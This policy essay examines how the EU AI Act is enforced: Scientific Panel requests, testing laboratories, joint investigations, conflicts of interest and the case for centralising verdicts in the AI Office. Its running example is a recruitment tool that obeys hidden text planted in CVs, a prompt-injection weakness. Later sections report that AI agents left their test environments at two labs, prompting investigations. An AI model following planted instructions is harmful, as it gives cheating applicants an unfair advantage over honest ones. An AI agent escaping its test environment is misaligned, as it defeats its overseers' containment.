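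The formula also assumes that the assessors are equally good. One specialist who is typically off by 2 points is more accurate than all five assessors combined when their correlation is 0.5. When specialists are scarce, it makes sense to send a case to the best one available and pay for a single independent check. The second assessor should write their own attacks, partly in another language, and run the tool themselves before reading the first report. Authorities can tell whether this lowers the correlation only by testing it on cases with a known answer.

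### Asking the Scientific Panel for help

Marcelin describes the Scientific Panel as a way to centralise expertise. The European Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The panel has 60 members with two-year terms. If enough suitable people apply, it must include one to three nationals of each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and nationals of those countries must fill at least four fifths of the seats. The Commission says most members work in academia, and its list includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

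The members sit in a personal capacity and don't represent their countries. The panel therefore resembles the scientific panels of the European Food Safety Authority more than EMA's committees, where member states have seats. It may meet the same resistance from national governments that the food authority has met. Portugal's authority has less reason to accept criticism of its test from three professors than from a committee that included its own engineer.

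The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the panel's rules. If Poland's authority wants help with the recruitment tool, it sends the AI Office a request that states the purpose and explains why the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of the request being complete. It must consider how busy the panel is and whether other countries will still get access. If it refuses, it must give reasons. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel.

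Two weeks is too slow for an emergency, since an authority has only seven days to act after a report of a serious incident. The panel is better suited to questions that can wait, such as whether 100 prompts are enough or whether a provider's explanation of a failure is plausible. The panel is also small, and most of its 60 members have other jobs. With three members on each request, 20 requests would occupy all of them, which is fewer than one request per member state.

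Member states may have to pay for the panel's help. The Omnibus set the fee at the rate the Commission itself pays the experts (Article 69, ai-act-law.eu). If that were €500 a day, three experts working ten days each would cost €15,000. An engineer at €120,000 a year would be cheaper only from the ninth case each year, assuming one engineer could do the work of three experts. The panel is therefore good value for a small country, although a country that can't afford engineers may hesitate over the fee too.

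The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative when a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk. A majority of the members must support the alert, which means 31 if all seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

The Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so on a plain reading it doesn't pay them for writing alerts. That seems a mistake, because an alert is all the panel can do when the AI Office hasn't noticed a problem. The pay rules could change. The EU has similar expert panels for medical devices, with EMA as their secretariat since March 2022, and the Commission later found that it had to revise their terms, including what it pays experts for work on guidance.

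The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no alert and no request from a national authority. It mentions the special meeting in October on loss of control, which also covered how easy models are to monitor and the prospect of self-improving AI. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions but not the requests for help, so a national authority could have made a request without it becoming public.

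### Laboratories, joint investigations and borrowed inspectors

Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". According to EuroAccess, these would test products for authorities, develop new ways of analysing AI systems, and work only for public bodies. They must also give independent technical or scientific advice when the AI Board, the Commission or a market surveillance authority asks for it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 84 AI Act Union AI testing support structures*.

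The Commission has prepared for this but doesn't seem to have designated any structure yet. In 2024 it offered €1.5 million for a pilot. The winner was to deliver a tested set of procedures and tools, training material for market surveillance authorities and recommendations for a permanent facility, according to Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*. No results seem to be public. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a call for a separate "EU evaluation capacity", to open in 2027. It would support the AI Office's work on advanced models, so it may be of little use to a national authority that needs to test a recruitment tool.

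A single laboratory would remove most of the reasons why two authorities get different scores, because there would be only one score. But any error it made would affect all 27 authorities. The Act allows the Commission to designate more than one structure, and two laboratories that write their tests separately would be a much better safeguard than one laboratory twice the size. They wouldn't need to test everything twice, because a serious flaw in either method would probably show up if each retested 30 of the other's systems a year.

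Joint investigations under Article 74(11) leave the testing with national authorities. Authorities and the Commission can propose to investigate a category of high-risk systems together if those systems pose a serious risk in at least two member states, and the AI Office helps to coordinate the work. Poland could attack the recruitment tool with hidden text while Portugal examines the provider's documents and Finland asks employers how they use the rankings. Each authority would still make its own decision, but from the same facts. No such investigation seems to have taken place, which is unsurprising because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The standing sub-group of market surveillance authorities would be the natural place to propose the first one. In *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), the European Commission asked member states to nominate the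 sub-group's members by September 2025.

Under the Omnibus text from the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office can also appoint experts, auditors and investigative teams from national authorities, if those authorities agree. It can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection for it in that authority's country. Both powers cover only the systems that the AI Office supervises, such as the chatbot in the running example. The AI Office must share its monitoring findings with the relevant national authorities. An inspector who spent six months on the chatbot would bring home experience that a training course would not provide. But an authority with two inspectors would lose one of them for those six months and may well refuse. The powers took effect in July 2026, and there is no public sign that the AI Office has used either.

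### Conflicts of interest and company secrets

Many of the people who understand advanced models best have worked for the companies that make them, or may want to. During their term, members of the Scientific Panel can't be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that might appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes these declarations. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the panel's secretariat, which checks for conflicts, and the Commission takes any it finds into account when assigning each task.

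These rules apply only during the two-year term, so a member could leave the panel and join a model company the next month. They also don't clearly cover a member whose university has a research contract with such a company, because the member has no contract of their own. Banning every such link would rule out many of the best candidates. Deciding task by task is more practical, as long as someone checks members' declarations. For example, a professor whose laboratory receives money from the chatbot's maker could still advise Poland on a tool built on a competitor's model.

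Weak rules on conflicts of interest can damage the whole institution. Chatzopoulou and colleagues describe how the European Parliament withheld the food authority's budget over concerns about its experts' conflicts of interest, after which the rules became stricter. EU law bars EMA's committee members and experts from having interests in the pharmaceutical industry that could affect their impartiality. Officials on loan from national authorities are less likely to have industry money, but they can have the same national bias as peer reviewers, so mixed teams are useful here too.

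Companies worry that sharing an expert between countries will expose their secrets, because more people see source code, test logs and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses. National authorities and panel members both have confidentiality duties, and the Commission can dismiss a panel member who breaks them. The rules are tighter when the panel wants documents from a model company. The rapporteur needs the support of a third of the members, or 20, and the AI Office must agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors see the documents, for a limited time, after the rapporteur has declared in writing what they are for and how they will be kept safe.

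The tighter rules protect companies well but make alerts harder to judge. If an alert rests on confidential documents, at least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority must vote without having seen them. These members can check the rapporteur's reasoning, but they can't tell whether the three who read the documents missed something, so their votes add very little protection against that kind of mistake.

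## The argument for a single European enforcer

Sharing experts still leaves 27 authorities to reach 27 verdicts. The alternative is to give both the testing and the decision to one central body. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI model has the same technical properties in every country.
2. Most national authorities can't test advanced models well.
3. Coordination can't close that gap in time.
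4. A central body would be capable and independent.
5. A central body should therefore reach the verdicts.

The European Commission relied on much of this argument for the Omnibus. In its November 2025 proposal to the European Parliament and Council, it argued that a single authority would greatly reduce the risk of conflicting decisions and let companies deal with only one regulator. It also argued that the AI Office could reuse what it learned from evaluating a model when examining systems built on it, and that member states were struggling to hire specialists. Outside the Commission, Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central enforcement of the rules on models avoids the fragmentation that has slowed data protection cases.

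Neither Christoph nor the Commission wanted to centralise verdicts on every AI system. The Commission asked to centralise them only for systems that run on a model from the same provider and for those inside very large platforms and search engines. It carried out no impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. But it could have considered an obvious alternative, which was to test systems centrally and let national authorities decide.

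### The same model in different places

If a recruitment tool follows hidden text instructions in 6% of cases in Warsaw, the same version does so at the same rate in Lisbon. Even a weakness in one language is present wherever the model is used, although it does less harm where few people use that language.

The risk does vary with place. The number of applicants who gain an unfair advantage is

applications × share with hidden text × share of hidden text that works

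If hidden text succeeds 6% of the time and 1% of 100,000 applications in Poland contain it, 60 applicants would move up the list. With the same number of applications in Portugal, only six would move up if 0.1% contained hidden text. The harm also depends on how many CVs recruiters read. Hidden text would harm honest applicants more in Poland if recruiters there read only the top ten CVs while Portuguese recruiters read every one.

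Whether this matters depends on the question. The Act sets the same requirements everywhere, so authorities should agree on whether the tool is robust enough to meet them. The choice between withdrawing it at once and giving the provider two months to fix it depends partly on how many people are exposed, which a national authority probably knows better than a European one. With the AstraZeneca vaccine, one European committee assessed the risk of blood clots for all member states, and governments then weighed that finding against their own infection rates and vaccine supplies.

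The use of the same model in different countries is a stronger reason for central testing than for central decisions. Central decisions are easier to justify for a chatbot that people use in much the same way across the EU, because centralizing them would sacrifice less local knowledge.

### Whether national authorities could manage together

Most national authorities probably can't test advanced models well. Six countries had named no authority by June 2026, and even the government institutes that specialise in testing got different scores for the same model. But much of what national authorities will have to judge is simpler. For example, they can test a CV-screening tool by planting hidden text in 100 CVs, which takes patience and some care with the scoring. Specialists are needed to find out whether a model can break into a computer network, but the AI Office is already responsible for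 that.

National authorities have coordinated quickly only where someone had the power to settle their disagreements. The Booking.com split lasted nine years and Germany kept its high termination rates for more than three, while the dispute over Melatomed took a little over four months because the procedure ended in a binding decision. Even four months is a long time in AI. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, so a verdict on the older model could have arrived after many users had switched to a newer one. A central body would save the time authorities spend negotiating with one another, but not the time the investigation takes.

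### The size of the AI Office

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Two days later, a Commission official put the number at 38, in an office of 145 people (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The differences between these counts are too small to matter much.

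About 40 people is probably more than any national authority will have for this work, but well below what outsiders recommend. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, put the whole office at about 85 staff in December 2024, with only 30 working on the Act, and wanted more than 200 the following year. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

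The Omnibus then gave the office more work. The Commission estimated that this would take 53 full-time posts, of which it could fill 15 by moving existing staff. The remaining 38 are presumably the 38 extra employees that it has since proposed. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described them as an expansion under way, but Soares reports that the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If they are for the Omnibus tasks, they will add little to the testing of models. The law promises the office "adequate resources" but leaves the number of posts to the EU's budget procedure.

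Even so, centralising looks like a good use of scarce people. Divided among the member states, the 53 posts would come to

53 / 27 ≈ 2 people per country

Two people can't cover cybersecurity, statistics and bias. The central office saves staff if each country would otherwise need more than two people for the same systems, which seems likely for any country that does its own testing.

Recruiting staff is harder than funding their posts. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Commission can recruit only EU citizens, faces pressure to balance nationalities, and has few Europeans with the right skills to choose from. National authorities recruit from the same small group, so when the Commission hires an engineer, it may be taking one from a national authority.

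Even with more staff, the office would still depend on the companies' own judgments. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that companies partly decide what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible, and Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the companies. A national authority would have the same problem and less leverage over the companies.

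### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

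The first big cases concern the agents that left their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The companies may dispute whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October.

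Critics think this is too slow. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face intrusion with silence. Axel Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, said that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such fast changes and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reported. Civil society groups had already complained in the spring about a delay in setting up the Advisory Forum (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). Before the powers took effect, a separate group of researchers and organisations had urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February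 2027.

The Commission answered in July that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies while it monitored the market. Virkkunen has since said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules.

The AI Office is not especially late by the Commission's own standards. According to Christoph, the Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act within months of the rules applying to the largest platforms in August 2023, and imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission had a larger and more experienced team for that work than the AI Office has. National authorities vary far more in speed. Italy acted against DeepSeek two days after sending its questions, while Ireland took two years to draft a decision on WhatsApp. One of 27 enforcers may move fast, but if there is only one, everyone has to wait for it.

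Under the Act, the Commission can end a case by accepting an AI company's commitments to reduce a systemic risk, making them binding and declaring that it sees no need for further action. That could fix a problem quickly, but if the commitments come with little explanation, nobody else will learn what the company did wrong.

### Trade pressure and independence

The Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially. The AI Office is part of the Commission, whose political leaders also negotiate trade with the United States, and most of the companies the Office supervises most closely are American.

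The pressure on the Commission is real. After it announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported. According to Uuk's summary, a September article in the *New York Times* described commissioners as undecided about stepping up AI regulation because of the economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow. Their hesitation concerned new rules more than individual cases. Virkkunen responded to American resistance by arguing that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

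There is no public evidence that trade concerns have delayed an AI case, and the Google fine is decent evidence that the Commission will penalise an American company even when it expects a bad reaction. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether politicians or a lack of staff had delayed a case. National authorities can also come under pressure. A small country where a few American companies employ many people may have more to lose than the EU as a whole, although pressure on that country would leave the other 26 free to act.

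A separate agency would be more independent than the AI Office, but would need a new law. An easier safeguard would be for the AI Office to publish its reasons whenever it declines to open a case that a national authority has asked for. At present it has to give those reasons only to that country's contact point.

### Learning from different national approaches

Some scholars see value in the differences that a single enforcer would remove. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's *Learning from Difference* (2008) describes a way of governing that they found in many fields of EU regulation. The EU and the member states agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress. National authorities pursue the goals in their own ways, then report their results and defend them to colleagues who tried something else. Everyone then revises the goals and methods based on the comparison. Sabel and Zeitlin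 thought this suited problems for which nobody yet knows the best solution, and that is largely true of testing AI.

On this view, a single enforcer's mistake affects every country, and no other verdict exists to expose it. Suppose each test method has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. With one enforcer, there is a 20% chance that all 27 countries miss it. If 27 authorities use different methods and never share their findings, an average of about five countries (0.2 × 27) miss it. The average harm is the same in both cases, and only its distribution differs.

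If three authorities do compare their results, and their mistakes have nothing in common, the chance that all three miss the flaw is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

A national authority that finds a risk can warn the other 26 countries. The benefit of having separate authorities therefore comes from comparing their judgments, and it shrinks if they make the same mistakes.

Europe's record of learning from differences between its national authorities is mixed. Outside researchers, rather than the medicines agencies themselves, published how often the agencies' safety warnings differed. The competition authorities compared their policies on hotel bookings but couldn't determine which had worked better. The DeepSeek cases were more productive because the Italian and German regulators published their legal grounds, which allowed scholars to compare them.

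Sabel and Zeitlin's argument holds for AI only if national authorities publish their reasons and compare results, including for systems they clear. The AI Act requires far less. Until the authorities do more, 27 separate judgments will have most of the drawbacks of variation and few of its benefits.

Even with good comparisons, weaker methods harm people in the meantime. If Portugal's test misses the hidden text, honest applicants there lose interviews until someone finds out. That may be acceptable while nobody knows which test is best, but not once Poland has shown that its test catches the flaw.

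A central enforcer could also create some variation by using two independent test teams. National authorities could check its work, since they can ask it to investigate systems they suspect. But they would first have to test systems they aren't responsible for, and an office with two inspectors has little reason to do that.

### What the states kept

The Omnibus divides the work between Brussels and the national capitals, though not quite as the Commission proposed.

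| | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Final law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that run on the same provider's model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Systems that run on a model from another company in the group | National authorities | AI Office |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | National authorities | National authorities |
| Critical infrastructure, courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions | AI Office, if they run on the same provider's model | National authorities |
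| AI inside very large platforms and search engines | AI Office | AI Office |
| Details of the AI Office's powers | For the Commission to define later | Mostly in the law itself |

The AI Office gained authority over corporate groups, while the states kept several sensitive sectors and won some procedural protection. Twenty-one governments sent written comments on one draft of the European Parliament and Council regulation in February 2026. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The vote is weak evidence of Parliament's views on centralising enforcement, because the same text also delayed the high-risk rules and banned AI that produces intimate images without consent.

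The official reason for the exceptions is that national authorities should keep responsibility where there is "specific sectoral supervision", in the words of the European Union regulation. This makes most sense for banks and medical devices, which already have specialised supervisors who know the companies and can judge an AI system as part of the whole business. Governments were presumably also reluctant to let the Commission inspect core state functions such as policing, border control and the courts. Power grids raise similar worries about national security.

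The exceptions probably matter less than they appear to. They apply only when the system and its model come from the same company or group, and few police forces or banks train their own general-purpose models. The exceptions for infrastructure and courts are more likely to apply, because a model company could easily sell an assistant to judges or grid operators. A national authority would then decide on the system, although the AI Office would know the model best.

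### Disputes at the boundary

Some disputes will be about which model a system runs on. Suppose the AI Office starts to investigate a recruitment tool that a model company sells and has built on its own model. If the company switches the tool to a competitor's model, national authorities appear to be responsible for the new version. The reverse could happen if a model company bought the outside firm that sells the recruitment tool while Poland was investigating it. The Garante lost its fine against OpenAI after a similar change during a case.

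Supervision could also be split when a tool is built into a large platform. The Commission has designated LinkedIn a very large online platform. If LinkedIn built the outside firm's recruitment tool into its site, the AI Office would supervise the tool there, regardless of who made the underlying model. Employers could still buy the same tool directly from the firm. The law could mean that the AI Office would then supervise the tool everywhere, or only on LinkedIn, with national authorities supervising it elsewhere. On the narrower reading, the AI Office and Polish authorities could reach opposite verdicts on the same software.

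Health advice is another likely source of disputes. Whether a chatbot that discusses symptoms is a medical device depends largely on what its provider intends it to do. If it is a device, national authorities supervise it, unless it is part of a very large platform or search engine, as ChatGPT is. In that case the AI Office applies the AI Act while national authorities still apply device law, so one could accept a feature that the other restricts.

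Even inside the Commission, two teams supervise a chatbot like ChatGPT, one enforcing the Digital Services Act and the other the AI Act. For AI in very large platforms and search engines, the assessment is supposed to start with the risk reports and audits that the Digital Services Act requires. But officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two teams connect their assessments and build a shared risk matrix.

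Companies have a reason to wait before disputing which authority is responsible for a case. If an EU court found that the case had belonged to a national authority, it could annul the AI Office's fine without deciding whether the company had broken the rules. The AI Office and the national authorities could lower that risk by agreeing in writing, at the start of each borderline case, who is responsible and why. Publishing a list of those agreements would also show companies and other authorities how responsibility is divided.
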